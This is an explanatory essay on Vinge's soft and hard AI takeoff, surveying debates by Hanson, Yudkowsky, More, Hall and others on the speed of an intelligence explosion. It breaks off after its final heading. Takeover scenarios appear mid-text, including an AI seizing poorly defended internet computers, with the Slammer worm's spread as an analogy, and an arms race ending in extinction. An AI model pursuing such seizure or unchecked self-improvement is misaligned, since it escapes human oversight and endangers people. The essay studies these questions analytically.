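# Soft and hard takeoff: Vinge's distinction and the physical limits on the speed of an intelligence explosion

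## What Vinge meant by soft and hard takeoff

AI takeoff is the transition from machines about as capable as people to machines far more capable than any person. Writers disagree about whether it will happen, when it might begin and how long it would last. The best-known distinction based on length comes from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. He called a transition that takes years a soft takeoff and one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours a hard takeoff.

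The length of a takeoff matters because it limits what people can do while it is under way. Over several years, governments can pass laws, engineers can find and fix faults, and rivals can catch up, but in four days they can do very little. The length also determines which physical obstacles matter. If a takeoff needs a new power station that takes five years to build, the wait would hardly hinder a twenty-year takeoff but could stop a four-day one.

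The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than Vinge's terms. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same again. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

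Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. His argument requires that each machine be able to improve on its maker, but it doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long each redesign takes. It applies equally to a series of machines built ten years apart, each slightly better than the last, and to a series completed over a weekend.

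Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quoted Good's passage at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, and tried to say more about the speed of an intelligence explosion. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers that become "awake", from large networks that wake up with their users, from interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or from biology. He called the event a singularity, a point where the old models stop working.

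Vinge thought this runaway would probably happen faster than any previous technical revolution, mainly because machine minds could run through possibilities so much faster than human ones. The event that set it off might surprise even the researchers who caused it. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that" and admitted that he could offer only analogies, choosing the rise of humankind among the animals. Since a month is about thirty times as long as a day, the phrase conveys abruptness but is a poor guide to duration.

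### The taxonomy of 1998

The words "hard" and "soft" appear in an exchange that the economist Robin Hanson organised to get sharper criticism of Vinge's singularity concept. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and for two weeks in September 1998 anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology.

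Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, sorted the possibilities into three "for planning purposes": the singularity doesn't happen or nobody can recognise it, there is a hard takeoff, or there is a soft takeoff. He gave no durations, but he did associate mechanisms with outcomes. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff with artificial intelligence. Intelligence amplification, which means making people smarter with computers, interfaces or biology, might develop slowly and then turn explosive. The gentlest route was "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as one growing superorganism. Vinge recalled a man at a 1982 AI conference who thought this version had happened centuries earlier.

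He also ranked the scenarios by likelihood as of 15 September 1998, while calling the exercise "really foolish". He put a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first, in which the runaway arises among a great many small networked processors. The second most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. The gentler routes, intelligence amplification and Metaman, tied for third.

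Vinge took that null case seriously, and in his replies to the commentators he proposed a mock law for it, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that a software system's maximum effectiveness grows with the logarithm of its hardware power, or S = k log H, where S is the effectiveness of the software and H is the hardware power. If H doubles every two years, log H grows by a fixed amount every two years. Exponential progress in hardware then produces only linear progress in software, and there is no runaway growth. Vinge said that he was not claiming the law was true, and that he had no measure of S.

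Another figure for the soft takeoff comes from Hanson's comment in the same exchange. He wrote that Vinge expected rapidly accelerating progress instead of a "soft take-off" that lasts "about a century". Hanson put both phrases in quotation marks, as if they were Vinge's, and they may come from one of the several media interviews in which Vinge had by then discussed the singularity. They are not in *Singular Visionary*, Kelly's (1995) Wired interview, which is the source of some of Hanson's other quotations. Vinge's own taxonomy also contains no number, so it seems safest to treat the century as Hanson's account of what Vinge thought.

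Hanson had hoped for a claim definite enough to test. But in the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged on the list, he concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes will come with superhumans. Hanson wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed, but that they were not part of the concept and Vinge would not elaborate on or defend them. This is somewhat harsh, since Vinge had sketched a reason for them. Still, a reader in 1998 could not have said whether a six-month takeoff was hard or soft.

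### The definitions of 2005

Seven years later, in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) described two cases for how long the transition through the singularity would take. In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people may not agree on when it began or ended. In a hard takeoff, it takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes "without obvious precursors".

Vinge's examples of a soft takeoff were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Hans Moravec's *Robot* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. His only example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983), in which a researcher injects himself with cells that he has engineered to think, and the cells start to rebuild him. Vinge had already cited Bear in 1993 for a picture of major changes within hours. Two of the three soft examples are works of futurology and the only hard one is fiction,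 but this is weak evidence about which form is likelier because it partly reflects who had written about each in detail.

A hundred hours is four days and four hours, and a year is nearly ninety times as long. Neither definition covers the weeks and months in between, which include the "month or two" of 1993.

The definitions also combine two tests: how long the transition takes, and whether anyone can see it coming. These can conflict, although Vinge wrote as though they would agree, and he did not say which should take precedence. Suppose AI systems improve in public for ten years, with everyone discussing what is coming, and the last step to superhuman intelligence takes three days. That is a hard takeoff by duration, but its precursors were obvious. Or suppose a secret project passes human level without anyone outside noticing and needs three years to go much further. That is a soft takeoff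 by duration, but the rest of the world had no more warning than in "Blood Music".

In 2005 Vinge wrote that the precursors of a hard takeoff would be like those of an avalanche or an earthquake. A forecaster can know for weeks that a slope carries far too much snow without knowing when it will slide. This fits the rest of his writing, because Vinge expected symptoms over years. In 1993 he listed the automation of higher and higher levels of job and the ever faster spread of ideas. In 1998 he added persistent technological unemployment and engineers' use of unpredictable, biology-like methods for their largest software systems. "Without obvious precursors" then means that there is no clear sign that a takeoff is about to begin, even if many signs suggest that one has become possible.

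### Minds or matter

Vinge's definitions don't specify what must have changed by the end of the 100 hours. It could be either of two things. A *capability takeoff* is a rise in what AI systems can do, whether or not the physical world has changed yet. A *material transformation* is large-scale change in physical things, such as factories, power plants, robots, cities and land use. A capability takeoff could in principle happen entirely inside existing data centres, whereas a material transformation requires people or machines to dig, haul and build.

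Several passages support reading Vinge as talking about minds alone. He told Kelly that his "very narrow" vision was that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than any human will follow soon after, and that this alone ends the human era. In the 2005 talk he said the essential change was creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. Damien Sullivan, one of the contributors to the posts by Finney and colleagues, gave an extreme case. He wrote that human beings might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist saw only a modest rise in gross national product.

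Other passages extend the takeoff to changes in the physical world. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, describes a talk in February 1995 at which Vinge joked about someone looking west shortly after the event and not remembering a mountain range there. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, took Vinge to mean that superhuman AIs would transform "themselves and their world" within a few years.

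Vinge's answers to his critics support the same reading. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that anyone who took off would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge replied that such beings would plausibly "soon have their own infrastructure". He also foresaw "throw-away" infrastructure, so good and easy to install that people would adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old kind. The philosopher Max More said Vinge assumed that *everything* would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks. Vinge did not object to "everything" and repeated that he expected a superfast transition.

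It seems most likely that Vinge defined the singularity by intelligence and expected the material world to change so soon afterward that he saw no need for separate timescales. Anyone who doubts that it would change so soon needs to time the two separately. If AI systems went from human level to far beyond it in four days, and the world's factories and power grids then took thirty years to change, the capability takeoff would be hard and the material transformation soft. Vinge's two words can describe that future only if the writer specifies which change each refers to. Much of the later argument about physical limits depends on the same distinction, since a critic who says that nobody can build a chip factory overnight and a defender who says that a program can improve overnight may both be right.

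Even if we consider only minds, it is unclear what counts as the end of a takeoff. In 1993 Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different and deeper kind. His example was a dog that thinks at enormous speed but is still a dog. In 1998 he granted that uploads (human minds copied into software) with faster clocks would look like a form of superhumanity to the outside world, even though the minds themselves would not become much greater. A takeoff that ends at weak superhumanity might need only more processors for a program that already works, but nobody knows how much more research strong superhumanity would take.

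### Why he hoped for the soft form

Vinge expected a hard takeoff but hoped for a soft one. He wrote in 1998 that a slow transition "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one". In 2005 he titled a slide "Hard takeoff as a Very Bad Thing" and explained that such an abrupt onset would be more like a natural disaster than a social or technological change, and quite possibly beyond any rational planning. He could picture it happening as a side effect of an innocent experiment or as an inadvertent marketing coup.

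Vinge's worst case was an arms race. In 1998 he asked readers to imagine two nations with military programs for superhuman intelligence, each convinced that final victory goes to whoever gets there first. Each spies on the other with better and better technology. In the last hours of the race, both sides take very large chances, and the result "might be a real extinction event". In this scenario, speed is dangerous even before any machine turns hostile, because two frightened governments have no time to check anything.

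Vinge argued in 1993 that each advance in automation gave such a strong competitive advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He recommended intelligence amplification instead. He thought it was probably easier to achieve than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. By 2005 his case rested more on safety. Thousands of researchers were already working on amplification, and he thought it might let people keep up as the runaway approached. It might not slow the transition, in his view, but it could bring some thought and control to it, and the internet could add very large numbers of people to watch and advise.

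Vinge passed on an objection from his friend Mike Gannis and accepted it as valid. Humans carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history in their heads, so an amplified human could be much more destructive than a machine that engineers design from scratch. Vinge answered that nobody can ban secret military research on amplification, so society should encourage public research and spread its benefits as widely as possible to keep any small group from getting there alone. That is a reasonable reply to the worry about who gets the power, but it does less to address the speed. In 1998 Vinge himself remarked that amplification might turn explosive once it happened, and might arrive unexpectedly from research that looked irrelevant, which counts against relying on it for a soft takeoff.

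Vinge's basic idea had not changed by 2008. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban recalls a March 2008 interview in which Vinge described the singularity as the creation of entities smarter than humans, which could lead to a future that people would struggle to comprehend. In *IEEE Spectrum* that June, Vinge stood by his expectation that the singularity would come by 2030, which is compatible with either a soft or a hard takeoff.

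### How later writers moved the boundaries

Later writers kept the contrast but changed the durations. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He measured from a machine of roughly human level to a radically superintelligent one, so his durations track capability and don't directly measure anything about factories. They also cover most of the gap Vinge left between four days and several years.

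The entry on AI takeoff at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, uses Vinge's terms but broadens the timescales of both. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, and a hard one takes minutes, days or months. The entry also uses a different endpoint. The system must be superintelligent and "capable enough to control the fate of civilization", which is a test of power and might or might not require new machinery. In *time will tell*, 3:AM's interview with Vinge, the interviewer described a soft takeoff as taking years, "maybe even decades", but Vinge's own definition gives only years.

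| | Shortest | Intermediate | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 2005 | Hard: perhaps under 100 hours | No name | Soft: years |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Fast: minutes, hours or days | Moderate: months or years | Slow: decades or centuries |
| Alignment Forum | Hard: minutes, days or months | No name | Soft: years or decades |

A three-month takeoff is hard in the Alignment Forum's usage and moderate in Bostrom's, but has no label in Vinge's. A three-year takeoff is soft for Vinge and moderate for Bostrom. Some writers define takeoff by how quickly the economy grows instead of by calendar time, so they measure economic output rather than intelligence.

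## The case for a transition in hours or days

Vinge expected the step from human-level to superhuman intelligence to be very quick because he thought progress speeds up whenever minds find a faster way to test ideas. He made the case briefly in 1998, in reply to Nick Bostrom, who had distinguished several meanings of "the singularity" and named the claim of extremely fast change "Verticality". Vinge called Verticality a plausible side effect of superintelligence and defended it "mostly by analogy" with past progress. When Max More objected to the same claim, Vinge only referred him to that reply.

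### Faster simulations

Natural selection tests a new design only by having animals live or die with it. Humans can run the test in their heads. A climber who is unsure of a branch can picture it snapping and choose a thicker one. A species that can't do this has to lose climbers for generations until most of those left are cautious by instinct. In 1993 Vinge wrote that this ability to simulate lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. People are now building devices that run simulations faster than a brain can, and he expected these to leave human progress as far behind as human progress had left evolution.

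A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would do about eleven years of thinking in 100 hours. At a million times the speed, it would do more than eleven thousand years. But Vinge didn't estimate how much thinking it would take to get from a human-level machine to a greatly superhuman one, so his argument supports a much faster transition but not a particular number of hours.

A simulation must also contain the right facts to replace a real trial. An engineer can test a bridge on a computer because other people have measured how steel bends and breaks. Without such measurements, a simulation gives wrong answers however fast it runs. This is less of a problem for AI research, because an AI is itself a program and researchers can test a new version by running it, although that also takes computing time.

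Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking get faster. He saw two problems with this claim, assuming growth in world output is a fair measure of progress. First, progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains ran at the same speed throughout. Second, computers became vastly faster over the last century, but progress hardly sped up. The second problem is harder for Vinge, because he could easily answer the first by accepting that other things besides processor speed also matter.

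Hal Finney, a software developer who posted on the Extropians list, defended the case for a transition this fast. He suspected that computers must supply a certain share of the world's thinking before they make a difference, and that they might not yet supply enough. He added that computers can run larger and more detailed simulations than a person can hold in mind, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did when it looked at billions of positions. If computers got problem-solving methods as good as people's, and their total power grew to millions of times humanity's, he thought problem-solving ability might plausibly grow by a similar factor.

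Hanson replied that even if total computer power is what counts, and it keeps growing at its present rate once it dominates the economy, the economy would double perhaps every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge. Such growth would be extraordinary for an economy but far too slow for a transition in 100 hours, which would require the machines to shorten the doubling time.

### The Slammer worm

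Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reported that by 2008 Vinge had a more specific scenario in mind. A research group tries variations of its general theory until an experiment succeeds, and the result transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". Vinge thought this was possible because of the known speed of malicious software, such as the Slammer worm, and the rise of humans among the animals.

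A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Each infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, and any vulnerable machine that received one started doing the same. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) calculated from traffic at monitored parts of the internet that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

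Growing from one infected machine to 75,000 takes only about sixteen doublings, or a little over two minutes at Slammer's initial rate. The worm took longer, partly because more and more of its copies went to machines that were already infected or immune. After about three minutes, the copies were also using so much of the network's bandwidth that they slowed each other down. Many administrators started blocking the worm within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

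Slammer spread so fast because of its design. Code Red, an earlier worm from 2001, also tried random addresses, but it had to wait for a response from each machine and doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer fit in a single packet that needed no response, which made its doubling time about 260 times shorter. This is probably the best evidence in the episode for Vinge's view, since a better program spread far faster without anyone building new computers for it.

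But Slammer spread without inventing anything. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), a security researcher discovered the flaw that the worm exploited in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. The worm's author may therefore have had about six months to write it. The author also made two mistakes in the code that picks random addresses, so each copy could reach only part of the internet. Every later copy had the same mistakes because the program had no means of detecting or correcting them.

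So Slammer supports only the end of Vinge's story, in which a finished program spreads after the experiment has succeeded. It doesn't show how long the research takes, or how quickly a successful AI could turn itself into a much better one. An AI would also be far larger than Slammer, which was 376 bytes long, about the size of a short paragraph. A one-terabyte program would take around 22 hours to cross a 100-megabit connection, Moore and colleagues' example of a fast one, and the receiving machine would have to be powerful enough to run it. Faster links would cut the time, so copying an AI to many suitable computers within 100 hours seems quite possible, but the worm is much weaker evidence that an AI could become superhuman in that time.

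### The rise of humans among the animals

Vinge's other reason was that early humans could make changes orders of magnitude faster than other animals. If people build systems that are as far beyond humans as humans are beyond animals, he argued, a similar runaway might follow. In 2005, after listing the printing press, agriculture and fire, Vinge had already suggested that the rise of humans was perhaps the closest analogy to the singularity.

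The human rise was sudden only by comparison with evolution. If it took the hundred thousand years that Hanson mentioned, fitting the same amount of change into 100 hours would require a speedup of nearly nine million times. Vinge put the human advantage over natural selection at thousands of times. If machines outpaced people by a factor of one thousand, a hundred thousand years of change would take a century, and a factor of ten thousand would reduce that to ten years. Taken at face value, the analogy therefore implies a soft takeoff. A defender can say that machines might have a much larger advantage than humans had, but the case for a hard takeoff then depends mainly on the estimate of that advantage rather than on the analogy.

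John Clark, a contributor to the list discussion, suggested one reason why the advantage might be larger. People can pass on knowledge through culture but can't pass on an improved brain, whereas an AI could pass every improvement in its design directly to its successor. Hanson agreed that this would make change faster if all else were equal, but replied that the dispute was over how much faster and whether all else was equal.

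Hanson also explained the rise of humans differently. He thought the important step was general language, which let people combine many skills and spread inventions widely. Other animals have impressive specific skills but can barely form or communicate abstractions. He used this explanation to argue that people could understand superhuman minds, but it also matters for the speed of a transition. If humans pulled ahead by crossing a threshold from narrow to general abilities, a smarter machine wouldn't get the same boost from crossing it again. There could be another such threshold, but the human case gives no particular reason to expect one.

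In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) still considered the rise of humans the most recent analogue, but he had come to think that the Cambrian Explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago, might be more like what was happening. The Cambrian Explosion took millions of years. Vinge thought the coming era could see as much variety and change "in decades", which would be much faster but still far slower than a hard takeoff.

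### Yudkowsky's fraction of a second

The fastest estimate in the 1998 exchange came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the earlier of his two stages, which he called the Horizon, the first beings smarter than humans speed up technology and disrupt society, and this can last a generation. Then someone writes a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own code. He thought writing one would usually take under a year. Smarter programs then build still smarter ones, and he wrote that this entire self-improvement stage "can take a fraction of a second" and can start from a program well below human level.

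The fraction of a second that people quote covers only part of Yudkowsky's sequence, which could last decades once the Horizon is included. He was also less exact about the ending on the mailing list. He wrote that with as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He expected the singularity "somewhere between one hour and one year later". That range spans a factor of nearly nine thousand, from well inside Vinge's hard takeoff to the edge of his soft one.

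Yudkowsky said he had only an amateur's understanding of the fast machinery this last step required. He relied on Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical machines that build products molecule by molecule), for the claim that such machinery could exist. He formed his views on programming himself, but his confidence about speed depended partly on Drexler's judgment.

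His simplest illustration of the feedback was about computer speed. Suppose that human-equivalent computers do the research on faster computers and need two years to double their own speed. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them another two years of subjective time but only one year on the calendar. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

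In theory, the speed becomes infinite after four years. After eight doublings, about 137 hours remain, so all further growth happens in less than six days. The same process therefore looks like a soft takeoff if you measure from human level, but a hard one if you measure from near the end.

Hanson called this the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen, but he didn't think it fitted the computer industry's record. If the doubling time depended on how much thinking goes into chip research, it should have fallen as the number of researchers grew. He saw no sign of this over the previous half century, and he didn't expect that doubling the number of researchers the next year would halve the doubling time. Damien Sullivan similarly argued that the loop had been running for years, since engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. Growth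 had so far been exponential, and he saw no reason why it should become explosive.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the series as an introduction to positive feedback and did not consider it a plausible scenario. Nobody could justify an endless run of doublings that each took the same amount of thought. He still believed the real process would be faster, because the series left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. He claimed no authority on the first two, so the disagreement was mostly about the effect of improving the quality of thought.

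### One jump or many

In his comment on Vinge, Hanson argued that being smarter, or having a faster clock, lets an economy complete its calculations in less time, which lowers the cost of some kinds of production and produces a one-time increase in output. If an economy grows by 3 percent a year and better thinking raises its output by a fifth, it becomes a fifth larger than it would otherwise have been but still grows by 3 percent a year. Hanson found little support in the economic literature for any simple direct relation between growth rates and either intelligence or clock speed.

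He also argued that early work tends to use up the easiest improvements. If an engineer's job were to make herself 1 percent smarter, again and again, and the task stayed equally hard, each round would take less time than the one before and her intelligence would explode. But schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so further years of schooling eventually add less, and factory workers' productivity improves more slowly over time. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century without the rise accelerating. Computers made engineers much more capable, but "their design tasks got harder", as Hanson put it, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, did not speed up.

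Yudkowsky replied, in the posts by Finney and colleagues, that the researcher keeps improving too. Once technology can raise intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already happened. As Hanson said, a single improvement in thinking gives a single jump, but if the jump also produces a better researcher, that researcher can produce another. Hanson's examples of schooling and computers don't fully answer this, because they helped engineers without redesigning their brains, which are the most important part of the loop.

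The reply doesn't remove the rising difficulty, and the outcome depends on whether difficulty or research speed grows faster. Suppose each improvement doubles the researcher's speed. If every new improvement requires three times as much work as the last, each round takes one and a half times as long as the one before, and progress slows down. If it requires only one and a half times as much work, each round takes three-quarters as long, and progress accelerates. In that second case, all the rounds together take four times as long as the first, so the whole takeoff lasts four years if the first round takes a year, and four days if it takes a day. Feedback can explain why a takeoff would speed up, but the takeoff will last only hours or days if the first rounds are already very short.

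### The debate of 2008 and the report of 2013

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the posts, uses "foom" to mean an AI's very rapid improvement of its own abilities.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools by using them on each other, keep the best versions to itself, and then suddenly take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his skilled team worked on this for years. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools take thousands of small insights,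 which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

Yudkowsky's answer rested mainly on what he called "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. In his view, this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. The mouse made Engelbart's engineers somewhat more productive but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code changes the system doing the improving. Hanson replied that he didn't see that AIs had more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

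Yudkowsky also argued that a sudden insight could let an AI improve greatly without a long run of small gains. Some discoveries make a whole class of problems much easier at once, as calculus did for problems about motion, and an AI might make one about its own design. This is a fair answer to the claim that progress must always be gradual. It is a weaker answer to Hanson's point about thousands of small insights, because a single breakthrough doesn't supply all the detailed knowledge that practical work requires. Nobody can say, either, whether an AI would take an hour or ten years to find such an insight.

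Yudkowsky also raised the possibility that one AI might take over "all the poorly defended computing power on the Internet" and then defend it against other AIs. The Slammer comparison is most useful here, because the worm took over tens of thousands of machines within minutes. But taking over existing computers is a one-time gain of the kind Hanson described in 1998. An AI that expands from a thousand machines to a million has a thousand times the computing power, and it can't repeat the step once it has used up the supply. For a hard takeoff, the extra computers would have to make the AI capable enough before the supply ran out.

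Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reprinted in the same book, brought these arguments together. It treats the dispute as one about the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. One of his main pieces of evidence was that brains in the human line roughly tripled in size over about three million years, which he took as a sign that larger brains had continued to be useful. That is some evidence against Hanson's picture of easy gains running out early. But the larger brains did not make natural selection any smarter, so human evolution lacked the feedback on which Yudkowsky's argument depends. It may show that a brain much better than an ape's was possible, but not how quickly a mind would improve if it were redesigning itself.

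## The case that the physical world rules out overnight change

In his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium, Max More split Vinge's forecast into two assumptions: that superintelligence will follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI, and that everything will then change within weeks at most. More doubted both, but he found the second harder to believe because he expected slow laboratories, factories, markets and governments to limit what a superintelligence could do.

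### More's argument

More wrote a short comment and not a formal proof, but his reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. To change the world drastically, a superintelligence needs experiments, money, the cooperation of other people and organisations, and physical work.
2. Each of these has its own pace, and faster thinking does little to shorten it.
3. A change can't be complete before the slowest step that it requires.
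4. So even if superintelligence appears suddenly, its effects on the world will be gradual.

More called the result "a Surge, not a Singularity". He expected change to accelerate beyond anything people are used to, but he thought a superintelligence would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations in the economy, and that the old rules would survive for years.

Step 3 is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the first two. More's evidence for step 2 came mostly from business. Firms had used computers for decades, he wrote, but productivity had visibly improved only in the previous few years, after companies reorganised their work around the machines. He repeated the example in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an exchange with the inventor and futurist, and complained that forecasters rarely allow for the lag between a technology and its use. The example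 is good evidence about how quickly human organisations change, but weaker evidence about experiments and building work, for which More gave no examples.

He also thought the number of superintelligences mattered. One or a few would barely speed up the world economy. Millions of very fast human-level minds working together on science and technology would bring "impressively swift improvements", but he still didn't expect a sudden break.

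Two concessions narrow More's conclusion a good deal. He granted that "purely ratiocinative advances", which need only reasoning, may be less constrained. His argument therefore doesn't exclude a capability takeoff in a few days if AI research turns out to be mostly reasoning. He also wrote that physical changes will take time unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics arrive before the superintelligence does. In that case fast machinery would already exist for the superintelligence to use, and step 2 would fail for physical work.

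The conclusion depends on the order in which people invent things. Nick Bostrom, in his comment for the symposium, guessed that either superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology would fairly soon lead to the other. He agreed with More that a superintelligence without nanotechnology would not turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days. But he thought it could radically change important features of the world in a very short time, especially if we count thought and experience among those features.

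Gregory Benford put a similar objection in mathematical terms. He wrote that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such terms always exist. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to race ahead of everyone else.

Suppose a quantity *x* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *x*². It becomes infinite after one unit of time. If friction subtracts *rx*³ from the growth rate, *x* levels off at 1/*r* instead, so Benford is right that even slight friction removes the infinity. But if *r* is one millionth, *x* still passes 500,000 at almost exactly the moment when it would have become infinite without friction. Friction delays the growth noticeably only if it is already large near the start. Vinge replied to Benford that he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and that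 some apparently immutable barriers "may simply be misconceptions on our part".

### Why a young AI would buy its chips

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has written about nanotechnology and AI, thought that many stories of an overnight takeoff were circular. In 2008 he wrote that they seem to assume "hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point of the self-improvement process". An AI that redesigned its own programs, chips and power supply in one night would already have to be better than specialists in all those fields, and an account of takeoff needs to include where that ability came from.

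Hall advised a young AI to specialise in whatever it did best and buy everything else. In *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, Tyler quotes Hall's reasoning that an AI might get better at making chips, but Intel will too, so "you'll always be better off buying". This is the ordinary economic case for trade. If an AI can earn $1,000 an hour by writing software, it loses money if it spends an hour on chip work it could buy for $200, even if it would do the work better than the supplier.

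Tyler agreed that a superintelligence would start by trading, but he didn't think it would always continue. If it had ideas for better chips, it might share them with Intel. If antitrust regulators blocked the deal, it might get impatient, develop its own chips and overtake Intel. Hall had also argued that an AI must spend most of its resources on earning a living, which leaves little for self-improvement. Tyler answered that if the AI's income were very large, even a small share of it would be an enormous research budget.

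Both of Tyler's replies seem right, but neither implies a much faster transition. A customer can get a chip quickly if the seller has it in stock, but has to wait if it still has to be made. An AI that builds its own chip factory has to wait even longer. Hall's advice is best understood as explaining why the early part of a takeoff would go at roughly the speed of the market.

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), Hall calculated from Moore's law that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run a thousand times as fast on hardware of the same cost. It could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. But he doubted that a single AI could improve itself without limit, because individuals get stuck in their own assumptions. Science keeps advancing because a community tries out different ones. He concluded that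 an intelligence explosion requires a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and would therefore happen more slowly than people had imagined.

Some of Hall's supporting reasons now look weaker. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming became one of the first jobs in which AI systems were widely useful. His point about communities also becomes somewhat weaker once a program is good at AI research. As Tyler noted, anyone with enough computers could copy such a program as soon as it had matured, whereas people can't copy a human expert.

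Ben Goertzel, who has long worked on human-level AI, agreed with Hall that a new AI would do well to use its intelligence to get rich. He added that its talents might lead companies and governments to spread its software through society. In 2014 he wrote that he was sceptical of a takeoff in five minutes but found about five years reasonable for the step from human to superhuman level, which he called a "semihard takeoff". Five years is more than 400 times as long as Vinge's 100 hours, so it counts as a soft takeoff by Vinge's definitions. "Semihard" makes sense if you compare five years with the decades that laws and power grids can take to change.

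### Intel as a superintelligence

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, argued in February 2014 that self-improving superintelligences already exist. He made the case in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, a guest post on Charles Stross's website, and soon followed it with a second post there, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. His example was Intel, which uses tens of thousands of human brains and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. The result has been Moore's law, which is fast by industrial standards but takes years per doubling. Naam also thought that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to create.

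SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) endorsed both posts and concluded that a hard takeoff is unlikely in our lifetimes. Hertling mildly disagreed in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). He compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, where the answer depends on several probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough.

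Tyler had put a version of this argument to Yudkowsky in 2008, much as Damien Sullivan had in 1998, pointing out that engineers already use computers to design chips. Yudkowsky replied in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by asking how much the next generation of chips would be delayed if Intel's engineers could only use computers of the kind available in 1998. If the delay would be modest, better computers contribute only modestly to chip design, and most of the work still depends on the engineers' unchanged brains.

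This reply is good because Intel's loop has two slow parts. Its engineers think at human speed, and its factories take time to build and run. Intel's history shows that a loop with both slow parts produces steady growth rather than an explosion, but we can't infer from it what would happen if machines replaced the engineers. Suppose a new chip takes two years, with eighteen months for design and six for manufacturing and testing. If the designers became a thousand times faster, the design would take about half a day, but the chip would still take six months. Intel would progress four times as fast, which is a huge gain but nowhere near a transition in 100 hours.

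### What can forbid and what can only delay

The laws of physics, present engineering and institutions all limit the experiments, money, cooperation and physical work that More describes, though these limits differ in strength.

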